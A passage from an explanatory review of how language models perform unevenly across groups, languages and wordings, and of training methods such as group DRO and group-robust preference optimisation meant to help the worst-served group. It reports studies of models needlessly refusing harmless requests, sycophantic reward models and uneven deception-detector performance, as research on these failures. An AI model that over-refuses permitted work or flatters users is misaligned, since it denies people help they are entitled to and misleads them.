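Brito and colleagues conclude that larger models protect groups less evenly. In the Qwen 3 family, the overall refusal rate rose from 2% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 16% in one with 32 billion, while the standard deviation between groups rose from 0.4 to 6.2 points. The larger model refused 31% of the requests about Black people, but only 7% of those about people with mental disabilities and 8% of those about people with physical disabilities. However, the smaller model's refusal rates were even only because it refused almost no requests. With so little spread, its rate for every group must have been close to 2%, so the larger model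 protected people with disabilities better too.

Larger models also did not always refuse more often. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, refused 36% of requests, more than Qwen 3 32B, Gemma 3 27B (24%) or GPT-4o mini (28%).

Brito and colleagues then used DPO to train this small Llama model to favour refusals over harmful answers. They left all requests about Native Americans out of the training data. The refusal rate for those requests still rose from 32% to 73%, so the training carried over to a group it had not covered. But this was the only group they held out, and models had already protected it about as well as the average group, so the result does not show that the most neglected groups would gain as much. The tests also contained no harmless requests, so the trained model may simply refuse more of everything, including ordinary questions about Native American history.

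### Languages left out of training

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) used training data covering 44 languages and held out another 16, instead of holding out one group. Their benchmark covers all 60 languages. It starts from 200 harmful requests and includes several versions of each, along with harmless requests that have similar wording.

English results were a poor guide to the other languages. Olmo 3.1 32B complied with none of the original English requests but with 13.7% of the translated ones on average. Llama 3.3 70B complied more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%).

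Neuwinger and colleagues trained several smaller open models on refusals and helpful answers, and then applied DPO. They give results by language for three of the models. On average, the untrained languages ended up almost as well protected as the trained ones. Apertus 8B's rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 11.0% to 2.3% in untrained languages and from 10.2% to 1.1% in trained ones. The final rates in untrained and trained languages were 3.3% and 2.8% for Olmo 3 7B, and 2.1% and 2.0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

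The results for individual languages are less uniform. The table compares the mean across non-English languages with the result for the worst language, before and after training.

| Model | Complied with harmful requests, mean | Complied with harmful requests, worst language | Refused harmless requests, mean | Refused harmless requests, worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 31.8% (Amharic) → 9.7% (Zulu) | 10.3% → 6.3% | 24.0% (French) → 27.3% (Yoruba) |
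| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 38.6% (Korean) → 23.1% (Amharic) | 2.7% → 19.8% | 11.3% (Chinese) → 45.1% (Swahili) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 30.9% (Nepali) → 6.4% (Zulu) | 4.5% → 5.3% | 14.5% (Vietnamese) → 16.4% (Icelandic) |

For Apertus, Zulu (9.7%) and Hausa (6.9%) account for most of the remaining difference between trained and untrained languages. The other 14 untrained languages average 1.4%, close to the 1.1% for trained languages.

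Olmo became less safe in Amharic, where its compliance rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was in the training data. This was the only increase among the 177 combinations of model and language. It is unlikely to be due to chance, because the rise is about five standard errors even if all versions of a request count as one case, which leaves only 200 cases.

Olmo may have become better at writing Amharic. Before training, its lowest compliance rates outside English were in Welsh, Armenian, Amharic and Georgian, which it probably handled badly. A model that can't write a usable answer in a language will seem safe in it, and training that improves its command of the language can remove this accidental protection.

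The rate of needless refusals in the worst language rose after training in all three models, even in Apertus, whose mean rate fell. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so some of these refusals may have been reasonable. But Olmo's rate in English stayed at about 10% while its rate in Swahili rose from 0.3% to 45.1%, and doubtful labels are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

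### Less protection at a higher cost

A model can also answer a harmless question but leave out useful details because of its safety training. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this loss in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They compared four large open models with versions of the same models that lacked their refusal behaviour. Both versions answered 300 harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts in each language, and a model judge chose the more helpful answer. For a language L, the cost of safety training is

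cost(L) = the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the version without refusal behaviour.

They measured the benefit on a separate set of harmful requests:

gain(L) = unsafe answers without refusal behaviour − unsafe answers with it,

where both terms are shares of all answers. Comparing two versions of the same model helps to separate the effect of safety training from the model's general weakness in a language.

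In most cases, safety improved less in the other languages than in English, and usefulness fell more. In Chinese, safety improved almost as much as in English, but usefulness still fell more in most of the models. Refusals explained only part of the drop in usefulness. On two of the three prompt sets, the two versions refused about equally often, so most of the drop came from answers that were less practical or less complete.

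Qwen 3 32B was an exception, with its highest cost in English (57.4%), followed by Chinese (55.6%), while Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai were between 44% and 47%. With 300 prompts per language, the difference between English and Chinese could easily be chance, but the other differences are probably too large for that. The lower cost in Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai came with weaker protection from Qwen's safety training for speakers of those languages.

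Removing refusal behaviour might damage a model more in some languages than in others. To check this, Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen 3 8B that differed in only 20,000 examples, with English safety data in one version and general instructions in the other. The negative effect of the safety data was again largest in English, at 57.9%, compared with 40% to 44% in the four other languages tested. This supports the earlier result for Qwen, but does not directly support the opposite pattern in the other models.

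An evaluator needs to find the worst language for harmful compliance and the worst for needless refusals, because a model can do well on either measure by failing completely on the other. For example, a model that refuses every request in a language never complies with a harmful one. After training, Olmo complied with only 1.0% of harmful requests in Swahili, tied for its lowest rate, but Swahili also had the most needless refusals. In Amharic, it had no needless refusals but the highest rate of harmful compliance.

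Even reporting the worst language for needless refusals and the worst for help with harmful requests can miss a language that is second worst on both. Adding the two rates together would find it, but would treat a needless refusal as equally bad as help with a harmful request. Reporting both rates for every language and setting a separate limit for each rate is safer.

### The same request in different words

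The wording of a request can also change how well a model responds. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) studied this with seven models, now long out of date. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and the researchers checked and revised them to keep the original meaning and sound natural. A model judge estimated the probability that the tested model's answer was better than one from GPT-4 Turbo, so 50% means the two were equally good.

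For each request, Cao and colleagues recorded the score for the original wording and the average, lowest and highest scores over all eleven wordings. They then averaged each of these over all requests.

| Model | Original wording | Average wording | Worst wording | Best wording | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.6% | 19.5% | 5.4% | 43.5% | 13.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 27.5% | 24.0% | 4.8% | 52.1% | 16.3 |
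| Llama 2 70B | 32.2% | 29.2% | 9.4% | 54.9% | 15.6 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 16.3% | 15.3% | 4.4% | 36.6% | 11.8 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 29.6% | 31.0% | 8.7% | 62.4% | 19.1 |

Larger models' scores varied more between wordings than those of the smallest model in the same family, though a weak model has less room to vary because many of its scores are already close to zero. On their worst wordings, the largest Llama still scored 1.7 times as high as the smallest, and the larger Gemma scored twice as high as the smaller.

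It was hard to predict which wording of a request would lead to a poor answer. Hardly any wording was the worst for all models. When Llama 2 70B was shown the best and worst wordings of a request and asked which would lead to a better answer, it chose correctly only 59% of the time.

The worst score also depends on how many wordings the evaluator tries. For Llama 2 70B, it was 29.2% with one wording, 21.0% with two, 14.0% with five and 9.4% with eleven. It was still falling at the eleventh, so an untried wording could score lower. Some of the fall may come from taking the minimum of noisy scores. To find out how much, an evaluator could collect eleven answers to the same wording and take the lowest score.

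Cao and colleagues also combined each model's predictions for all eleven wordings into a single answer. The answer then no longer depends on which wording the user chose, but producing it takes several times as much computation. Llama 2 70B scored 31.4% this way, slightly above its average, but Llama 2 13B fell from 24.0% to 17.3%.

A minimum over wordings is different from a minimum over groups. Let s(i, j) be the score for request i in wording j, and let N be the number of requests. Then

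worst-prompt score = (1/N) × [minⱼ s(1, j) + minⱼ s(2, j) + … + minⱼ s(N, j)].

This takes the minimum for each request and then averages those minimums, whereas a worst-group score averages over the requests in each group and then takes the minimum of those averages.

The result depends on whether the evaluator takes the minimum across wordings before or after averaging across requests. Suppose an assistant scores 90% on one request when the user is polite and 10% when the user is blunt, and the reverse on another request. The worst-prompt score, which averages the lowest score on each request, is 10%. If the evaluator treats polite and blunt wordings as two groups, each group averages 50%, so the worst-group score is 50%. When every request has one version in each style, the worst-prompt score cannot exceed the worst-group score, because the assistant's score on a request in any style is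 at least its lowest score on that request.

A worst-prompt score averages over requests, so it can still hide poor performance on one topic. If a model scores 80% on health requests and 20% on law requests under the worst wordings, with equal numbers of each, its worst-prompt score is 50%. An evaluator who wants to protect people with legal questions from an unlucky choice of words should compute the worst-prompt score separately for each topic and report the lowest.

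Newer models are also sensitive to wording, though the available tests measure other behaviour. In one of Neuwinger and colleagues' two test sets, all seven models compared complied with paraphrased harmful requests more often than with the main version, by up to 3.7 percentage points. In the other set, paraphrasing did not have this effect. These are differences between averages, so single requests may vary far more. Small changes of detail also mattered. Testing each wording with only one set of details would have missed about half of the wordings that led to a harmful answer with at least one set.

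### One threshold for many domains

A system that is more reliable on some questions than on others can answer the ones it is likely to get right and pass the rest to a person. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, built such a system for multiple-choice questions. Three language models debate each question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system looks up earlier questions on which the models had reached a similar level of confidence, and computes a cautious estimate of the chance that the current answer is right:

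lower bound = share correct among k similar questions − b − √(ln(TM/δ)/(2k)).

Here b allows for differences between the current question and the similar ones. The last term allows for chance, where T is the number of rounds (4), M is the number of values of k that the system tries (3), and δ is the accepted probability that a bound is too high (3%). The system answers as soon as the lower bound reaches a threshold, and defers to a person if this hasn't happened after the last round.

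Wang and colleagues set one threshold for each benchmark, based on a limit on the share of all questions answered wrongly. The table shows the results.

| Benchmark | Errors if it always answered | Limit on wrong answers | Questions answered | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 8% | 33% | 84% | 96% |
| ARC (science) | 5% | 22% | 76% | 97% |
| MMLU-Pro (eight domains) | 16% | 38% | 71% | 94% |
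| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 24% | 31% | 28% | 89% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 28% | 77% | 53% | 83% |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 34% | 76% | 9% | 70% |

The system stayed within its error limit on every benchmark, but this is weak evidence that the method is safe, because a system that always answered instead of deferring would also have met every limit. The accuracy figures are more informative, and they were lowest on GPQA and MuSR. On MuSR, the system answered no questions in 8 of 10 random splits of the data. Wang and colleagues attribute the very high limits on these two benchmarks to too little calibration data, and do not present them as settings to use.

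Results for a whole benchmark can also hide differences between its domains. The system measures similarity using only the probability of the leading answer and its margin over the second, so it doesn't take into account whether a question is about law or physics. Suppose that, at the same level of confidence, the models are right about 95% of physics questions and 75% of law questions. If the similar questions are half physics and half law, the share correct is 85%. If we ignore the two deductions, a threshold of 80% would let the system answer both kinds, although it would get a quarter of the law questions wrong.

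On MMLU-Pro, the system gave wrong answers to 4.4% of all questions. If those questions were all in one domain that made up an eighth of the test, the system would have answered 35% of that domain wrongly, and the overall figure would still be 4.4%. Tools that monitor models can also perform unevenly. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the same deception detector scored 0.984 on one dataset and 0.374 on another, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

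The developer can compute a separate bound for each domain. Wang and colleagues prove that their guarantee extends to separate groups if δ is divided among them, but the system then has fewer questions to learn from in each group. If the eight domains of MMLU-Pro were equally large, each would have about 416 questions for the system to search. The largest k the system could use would fall from 512 to 256, and the deduction for chance would grow from 7.6 to 12.6 percentage points. The system would then defer more often, even in domains where a single threshold for all domains had worked well.

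## Can training raise the worst group's score?

Group DRO and similar methods raise worst-group accuracy on some kinds of data but not on others. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets of photographs, texts, X-rays and clinical notes. In their main comparison they withheld all group labels, so they had to run group DRO with each possible answer as a group. Averaged over the datasets, worst-group accuracy was 59.9% with ordinary training (ERM), 64.5% with group DRO and 66.2% with the best method. Four methods did worse than ERM.

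Most of group DRO's advantage comes from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, where worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 74.7%. The average gain over the other 11 datasets was 2 points, and group DRO did worse than ERM on five of them, including CivilComments and MultiNLI.

### Which problems respond to training

Yang and colleagues sorted the datasets by what was uneven in the training data. They also looked separately at the first part of a neural network, which turns an image or text into features, and the final layer, which turns the features into an answer. The table shows how worst-group accuracy differed from ERM's when they balanced the training data for only one part.

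| Problem in the training data | Balanced final layer | Balanced features |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading attribute goes with one answer | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| One answer is rare | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Cases with a certain attribute are rare | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Cases with a certain attribute are missing | −0.4 | −0.4 |

In the first two rows, ERM had already learned useful features but used them badly, so balancing the final layer was enough. Nothing helped in the last row, because a training method can give more weight to a rare group only if the group has some examples.

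Raising worst-group accuracy can also lower precision, the share of positive results that are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model detects 30 of them and wrongly flags 20 healthy patients. Another detects 45 but wrongly flags 95. If the ill and the healthy are the two groups, worst-group accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, while precision falls from 60% to 32%. In Yang and colleagues' data, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. They consider this alarming for medical diagnosis, where a false positive can lead to needless treatment.

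### Predicting deaths in hospital

Group labels don't guarantee an improvement. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* used labels for age, sex, or race and ethnicity. The researchers predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions for 212,140 patients at Stanford, and deaths in two databases of intensive-care patients. They compared ERM on all patients with training a separate model for each group, sampling the groups equally, choosing models by their worst group's score, and using five versions of DRO.

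None of these consistently beat ERM, whether for the average patient, the worst group or each group separately. In one of the few exceptions, equal sampling roughly halved the calibration error for Black patients in one task, so the predicted risks matched actual death rates more closely. DRO usually did worse than the simpler alternatives, and when the groups were age bands it made predictions worse, especially for younger patients.

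One reason may be that the group with the highest loss was not the group the model served worst. In the Stanford data, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, but only 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44. A model that used only these two rates would have a loss of about 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger, because outcomes are easier to predict when almost everyone survives. Group DRO therefore puts its weight on the oldest patients even if the model already predicts their deaths as well as possible. One of the five versions subtracted this unavoidable part of the loss, and it did the least damage to predictions for the young.

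The researchers concluded that better predictions for a group may require more patients from that group or more informative measurements. They cautioned that the methods might still help with small or very unbalanced datasets, since they had tested only large datasets and groups defined by one attribute at a time. Yang and colleagues also found a benefit from more data: image models had higher worst-group accuracy when they had first trained on larger and more varied collections.

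### Why the early results looked better

Sagawa and colleagues succeeded with group DRO on datasets in which a shortcut, such as using the background of a photograph to classify the bird, failed for a known group. The groups in the hospital data were not chosen to expose a shortcut. On that data, separate models for each group did no better than a shared model. This suggests that the shared model was not performing worse on some patients in exchange for performing better on others, although each separate model also had less data to learn from.

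Group labels matter when a model does badly on its worst group because it relies on a shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues used group labels both for training and for choosing settings, and group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues got 73.1% without group labels.

The way researchers choose among trained models can matter more than the training method. On six datasets, Yang and colleagues tested several rules for when to stop training and compared each with an ideal rule that always picked the model with the best worst-group accuracy. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy left worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the ideal on average, and 30.9 points below on CheXpert. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst class (the correct answer the model most often misses) left it only 1.8 points below on average and needed no group labels. If researchers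 choose a new method's settings by worst-group accuracy but ERM's by average accuracy, part of the improvement they attribute to the new method will come from the selection.

### Choosing what a language model reads

Before it becomes an assistant, a language model learns to predict text from many sources, or domains, and the developer must decide how much to take from each. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to make this decision. A domain can have a high loss simply because its text is unpredictable, as with deaths among the oldest patients. They therefore measured excess loss, which is the model's loss minus the loss of a reference model on the same text. The procedure has four steps:

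1. Train a small reference model on the usual mixture of domains.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, using each domain's excess loss per token to update its weight.
3. Average each domain's weight over the whole training run.
4. Train the large model in the ordinary way, on text sampled according to these averages.

They applied this to the Pile, a public collection of 22 domains. They used two models with 280 million parameters to set the domain weights for one with 8 billion, and this added 8% to the training compute. The share of general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of scientific papers from one large archive fell from 11% to 0.4%. The table shows the average loss per token on new text, where lower is better.

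| Model | Worst domain | Macro average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, usual mixture | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| 8 billion parameters, new mixture | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| 1 billion parameters, usual mixture | 1.94 | 1.87 |
| 1 billion parameters, trained with group DRO | 2.11 | 2.02 |
| 1 billion parameters, new mixture | 1.92 | 1.83 |

The large model improved on all 22 domains, even those with a smaller share of the training data than before. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, and that what a model learns from the text in between carries over to other domains. The worst domain improved by 0.25 and the average by 0.24, so the result is better evidence that the mixture is good than that the method particularly helps the worst domain.

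Group DRO worked less well for training the final model. With 1 billion parameters, the model it trained was worse than the ordinary one on every domain. Xie and colleagues still got a slightly better model when they used the weights from that run to sample the text. They suspect the difference comes from how the weights are applied, since group DRO multiplies the loss on each domain by its weight, while the final model is trained on more or less text from that domain.

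### When people want different answers

After this first stage, developers often train a model on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) argues that a single reward model can't represent the preferences of groups that want different things.

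A standard reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), and predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

Suppose 80% of the people giving feedback belong to a group that prefers response A to response B nine times out of ten, and the other 20% belong to a group that prefers B just as often. In the combined data, A wins 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of comparisons. The reward model fits this by scoring A about 1.0 higher than B. To fit the majority, it would have to score A 2.2 higher, and to fit the minority, 2.2 lower. More data can't remove this error, because the model already fits the combined data perfectly. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the harm to a group has a lower bound that rises as the group gets smaller and its preferences become more unusual.

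The argument assumes that the reward model has no information about whose preferences it is predicting. With that information, it could score A higher for one group and B higher for the other. Even then, a language model that gives everyone the same answer would have to compromise.

Chakraborty and colleagues first sort people into groups by their choices. They assign each person to the group whose reward model best explains that person's comparisons, update each reward model on its members' comparisons, and repeat the two steps. They then train the language model to raise the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

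To show the problem, they trained single reward models on two simulated groups of users in different proportions.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% |

When trained on a 10:1 mix of majority to minority data, the reward model was 71.6% accurate on the majority but 42.0% accurate on the minority, worse than chance. A test set with the same mix would hardly have shown this, because overall accuracy would be (10 × 71.6 + 42.0)/11 = 68.9%, about the same as for a model trained on equal groups.

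Chakraborty and colleagues then trained language models with 7 billion parameters and compared their answers with those of the original model. On three pairs of groups, the max-min method won 55% to 58% of comparisons for the group it served worse. A single reward model trained on the 10:1 mix won 45% or 46% for the minority. The majority's win rate was also slightly higher with the max-min method.

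However, a single reward model trained on equal numbers of examples from both groups had a win rate of 52% to 54% for its worse group, so balanced data alone could produce much of the improvement. The remaining advantage of 1 to 6 points is small for a test with 50 prompts, where the standard error of one win rate is about 7 points. GPT-4 both played the users and judged the answers, so the experiment did not measure how satisfied any real minority would be.

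### Weighting groups in preference training

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid the separate reward model by building on DPO. For each comparison, let h be how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. The DPO loss is

−log σ(βh), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

and β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over all comparisons. Ramesh and colleagues instead minimise the average loss of the worst group, and they add the user's group to the prompt, so the model can give different groups different answers.

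The group weights change as in group DRO, except that the algorithm draws larger groups more often. To make up for this, it multiplies the weight of a group g by

exp(η × ℓ × N/N_g),

where η and ℓ are again the step size and the loss, N is the total number of comparisons and N_g is the number from group g. The same factor N/N_g scales the change to the model.

Because this objective could worsen the average, Ramesh and colleagues also propose a compromise with a parameter χ between 0 and 1:

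(1 − χ) × average of the group losses + χ × largest group loss.

Suppose one model has losses of 0.4 and 0.8 for two groups, and another has 0.65 and 0.7. The first model has the lower average loss (0.6 against 0.675), but the second has the lower maximum. If the compromise gives weight χ to the maximum and 1 − χ to the average, the second model has the lower combined loss when χ is above about 0.43. Ramesh and colleagues do not say how a developer should choose χ.

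One test of the method used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, and a model with 2 billion parameters. The preferred response to each question was the country's most common answer, and the rejected response was another answer chosen at random. Over five training runs, a version of the method produced a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst country than the same training without group weights, and the losses differed less between countries. The method increased the weights for the two countries on which the model had done worst before preference training. In simulations, it also beat a fixed weighting by group size when some groups were harder to learn than others. When groups were equally large and equally hard, it offered little advantage over ordinary preference training.

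### Newer methods

In 2025 and 2026, researchers extended this work to other kinds of training and other kinds of worst case. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups mathematics problems by how often the model currently solves them. As the model improves, problems move to easier groups. One version of the method gives more weight to groups with a high average loss. The other gives the model more attempts at problems where it learns most from extra attempts, without increasing the total number of attempts.

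On three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, these two versions raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by an average of 10.6% and 10.1% over ordinary reinforcement learning. These are relative gains, so a 10.6% gain would take a score of 50% to about 55%. The average score rose here rather than fell. But the groups are levels of difficulty, so a model could solve more hard algebra problems and still get worse at geometry.

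*TPO* (2026) modifies DPO to protect against changes in which response people prefer, in the prompts, and in how common each group is. The protection against changing preferences keeps training from widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses without limit, as ordinary DPO can.

Other methods described as robust do not use groups. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) protects against changes in mathematics and coding problems, and notes that earlier robust methods were often too cautious or needed extra computation. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers every reward model close to the learned one, in case the learned one is wrong. It uses regret, the shortfall from the best possible result under each reward model, because the lowest absolute reward is not always the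 right standard. Xie and colleagues measured excess loss for a similar reason.

### Has anyone tried this on sycophancy?

The experiments with group weights measured text prediction, mathematics, survey answers and preferences between responses, but not sycophancy or refusals. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the groups could be school subjects, or helpful and harmful requests, but they tested neither.

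The closest experiment on sycophancy is in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025). The researchers built training data in which correct responses tended to contain phrases such as "Yes, you are right", so that a reward model could learn to reward agreement instead of correctness. They then tested it on data where this link was weaker by varying amounts. Their method had substantially higher worst-case accuracy than the alternatives, and stayed within 0.05 of a reward model trained without the misleading link. The worst case here is the link strength that was most difficult for the model, rather than a topic such as relationships. A better reward model should help to train a less sycophantic assistant, but the experiment measured only the reward model.

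A developer who used group DRO against sycophancy would need to allow for grading errors. If a model judge misclassifies warmth as flattery, relationships could still appear to be the worst domain even after the assistant stopped flattering anyone. Training would then keep giving relationships extra weight, and might make the assistant cold, as the accuracy prompt did in FIGS. Subtracting the rate at which the judge flags answers that people consider good would reduce this problem, as excess loss does for unpredictable text.

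### Keeping a domain out of training

When a developer uses a group's score to choose between models, the chosen model's score for that group on the same data is too high on average. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings, each with a true score of 80% in the worst domain, and tests each on its own sample of 100 conversations. The standard error of each score is 4 points, so the best of the 20 scores will be about 87% on average. Testing all the settings on the same 100 prompts would make their errors partly coincide, which would reduce the exaggeration but not remove it.

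The remedy is to test the chosen model on new cases. The hospital researchers used 62.5% of patients for training, 12.5% for choosing models and 25% for the final test. If the assistant trained on conversations about relationships, new ones can still fairly test whether it has improved in that domain. They can't show whether it learned to resist pressure in general or only in quarrels between couples.

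To test whether training also helps in domains that nobody listed, the developer needs a held-out domain, one used neither in training nor in choosing the model. If training on relationships, careers and health also reduces sycophancy about spirituality, the developer has some reason to expect improvement in other unlisted domains. Yang and colleagues found that balancing the data did not help with attributes missing from training, so improvement can't be assumed. Neuwinger and colleagues' refusal training did carry over to most of the languages they held out, so the outcome can differ between behaviours and kinds of group.

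A single held-out domain may be easy. With six domains, the developer can train six models, leaving out a different domain each time, and report the lowest of the six held-out scores with its interval. This tests the training method rather than the final model, which will probably train on all six domains. It also stops being a fair test if the developer sees a poor result, changes the method and tries the same domains again.

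Testing on a new dataset does not always test a new domain. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trained models on questions from three collections and tested them on a fourth, MMLU. In both training and testing, a user suggested an answer to a question, so the test shows that the training carries over to new questions. It does not show whether the training carries over to a user who gives one side of a family quarrel. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) varied more between training and testing, including the type of sycophancy, the dataset and the wording of the user's objection. With new datasets, its full method did 5.2% to 9.2% better than a version without reinforcement learning, and with a new objection it did 9% better. An evaluator who reports a held-out result should therefore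 state whether the topic, the wording, the format or the kind of pressure was new to the model.

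## When is the worst group the wrong number to report?

Suppose one assistant behaves well in 99% of conversations in three domains and 70% in a fourth, while a second behaves well in 72% of conversations in each of the four. The second assistant has the higher worst-group score. But with 1,000 conversations in each domain, the first assistant fails 330 times and the second fails 1,120 times. Choosing the second would prevent 20 failures in the fourth domain and cause 810 more in the other three.

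The worst-group score does not reflect those 810 failures because it depends on only one domain. It does guarantee a minimum average for every mix of traffic, but the mix has to be extreme before the uniform assistant does better. If the fourth domain has a share w of the traffic, the uneven assistant's average is (99 − 29w)%, which drops below 72% only when w is more than 27/29, or about 93%. People who use an assistant only for the fourth domain would gain two percentage points from the uniform one.

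A two-point difference is also hard to measure. With 200 test conversations per domain, the uniform assistant's lowest observed score would be about 69% on average, because it is the lowest of four noisy scores. The uneven assistant would then have the higher observed minimum in roughly 60% of tests.

### Some groups are harder to serve

A group's low score does not always mean that a system treats that group worse. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) study models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient is ill. They show that even an optimal model, which predicts the exact probability of the outcome given the available information, generally performs differently across groups.

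For example, suppose the best possible assistant correctly answers 95% of routine questions and 60% of difficult ones, whichever group asks them. If 90% of one group's questions are routine, the assistant's score for that group is 0.90 × 95 + 0.10 × 60 = 91.5%. If only 40% of another group's questions are routine, its score for that group is 74%. The gap is 17.5 points, although the assistant answers each kind of question equally well for both groups.

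The evaluator can check this by reweighting the second group's questions. If each routine question has a weight of 2.25 and each difficult one a weight of one sixth, routine questions make up 90% of the weight and the group's score rises to 91.5%. The earlier calculation about pushback in Anthropic's data was a similar adjustment, but almost all of that gap remained.

The right adjustment depends on why the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues distinguish four simple cases.

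| What differs between groups | Example | What is equal across groups |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of cases | One group has more elderly patients | Performance on comparable cases, if the model doesn't use group membership |
| How common the outcome is | A disease is more common in one group | Rates of detection and false alarms, if the model doesn't use group membership |
| How the outcome depends on the recorded information | An unrecorded exposure makes one group more likely to fall ill | The meaning of a predicted risk, if the model is optimal and uses group membership |
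| How the outcome shows itself | The same disease causes different symptoms | The meaning of a predicted risk, if the model is optimal and uses group membership |

In the last two cases, reweighting the mix of patients would not generally remove the gap, and giving the model each patient's group should improve its predictions. Evaluators can't tell from the scores alone which case applies. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend that they state their assumptions about the causes and use reweighting alongside the ordinary group scores.

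Both kinds of score can mislead if the data leave people out in a biased way. Suppose hospital records include only patients whom doctors chose to test, and doctors test one group only when symptoms are severe. The records can't be used to measure how well a model detects mild cases in that group. An evaluation based on conversations that users chose to report has a similar problem if some groups report flattery less often.

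Errors in the reference answers, like a judge's errors, can make a group look harder than it is. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 95% of the time would score about 93% in a group where 2% of the reference answers are wrong at random, but 81.5% in a group where 15% are wrong.

Adjusting the score does not help the person who asks the questions. In the example with routine and difficult questions, someone in the second group gets a wrong answer 26% of the time, whatever the cause. That person needs the unadjusted score to decide whether to rely on the assistant. The adjusted score is better evidence for or against a claim of unequal treatment.

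### Regret, and the best score nobody knows

A developer who wants to know where improvement is possible can compute each group's regret:

regret = best achievable score − actual score.

Suppose a system scores 90% in a group where 99% is achievable and 72% in a group where 75% is achievable. The second group has the lower score, but the first has the larger regret (the gap between the achievable and actual scores), at 9 points against 3. Further work on the second group could gain at most 3 points.

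The idea comes from decision theory. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists minimax regret, proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage, as one of four rules for choosing when the probabilities of the outcomes are unknown. The rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. If the evaluator treats the better score in each domain as the best achievable, the uneven assistant's maximum regret is 2 points, in the fourth domain, and the uniform assistant's is 27 points, in each of the other three. Minimax regret therefore favours the uneven assistant, even though the uniform one has the better worst-group score.

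But this result depends on which systems the evaluator compares. Suppose the evaluator adds a specialist assistant that scores 99% in the fourth domain and 40% in the others. The best score in the fourth domain is now 99%, so the uneven assistant's largest regret rises to 29 points. The uniform assistant's largest regret stays at 27, so it now wins, even though neither original assistant has changed and hardly anyone would choose the specialist for general use.

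The true best score is usually unknown. The best system so far gives only a lower limit on it, so the calculated regret may be too small. Training a separate model on one group can help estimate the best score, but a small group may not have enough data to train a good model, as Koh and colleagues found with online comments. Human performance is not a reliable upper limit either, because a model may exceed it. The risk of underestimating regret is greatest for groups that every developer has neglected. If all assistants do badly in Amharic, each will have a low calculated regret there, and developers could use that figure as an excuse not to improve them.

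Evaluators should therefore report regret next to the actual score and say which system or method supplied the benchmark.

### Making the better-served groups worse off

A gap between groups can close because the group at the bottom improves or because the others get worse. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates the problem with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer can reclassify some Black patients whose risk is uncertain from low risk to high risk. The system then catches more of their cancers but also raises more false alarms.

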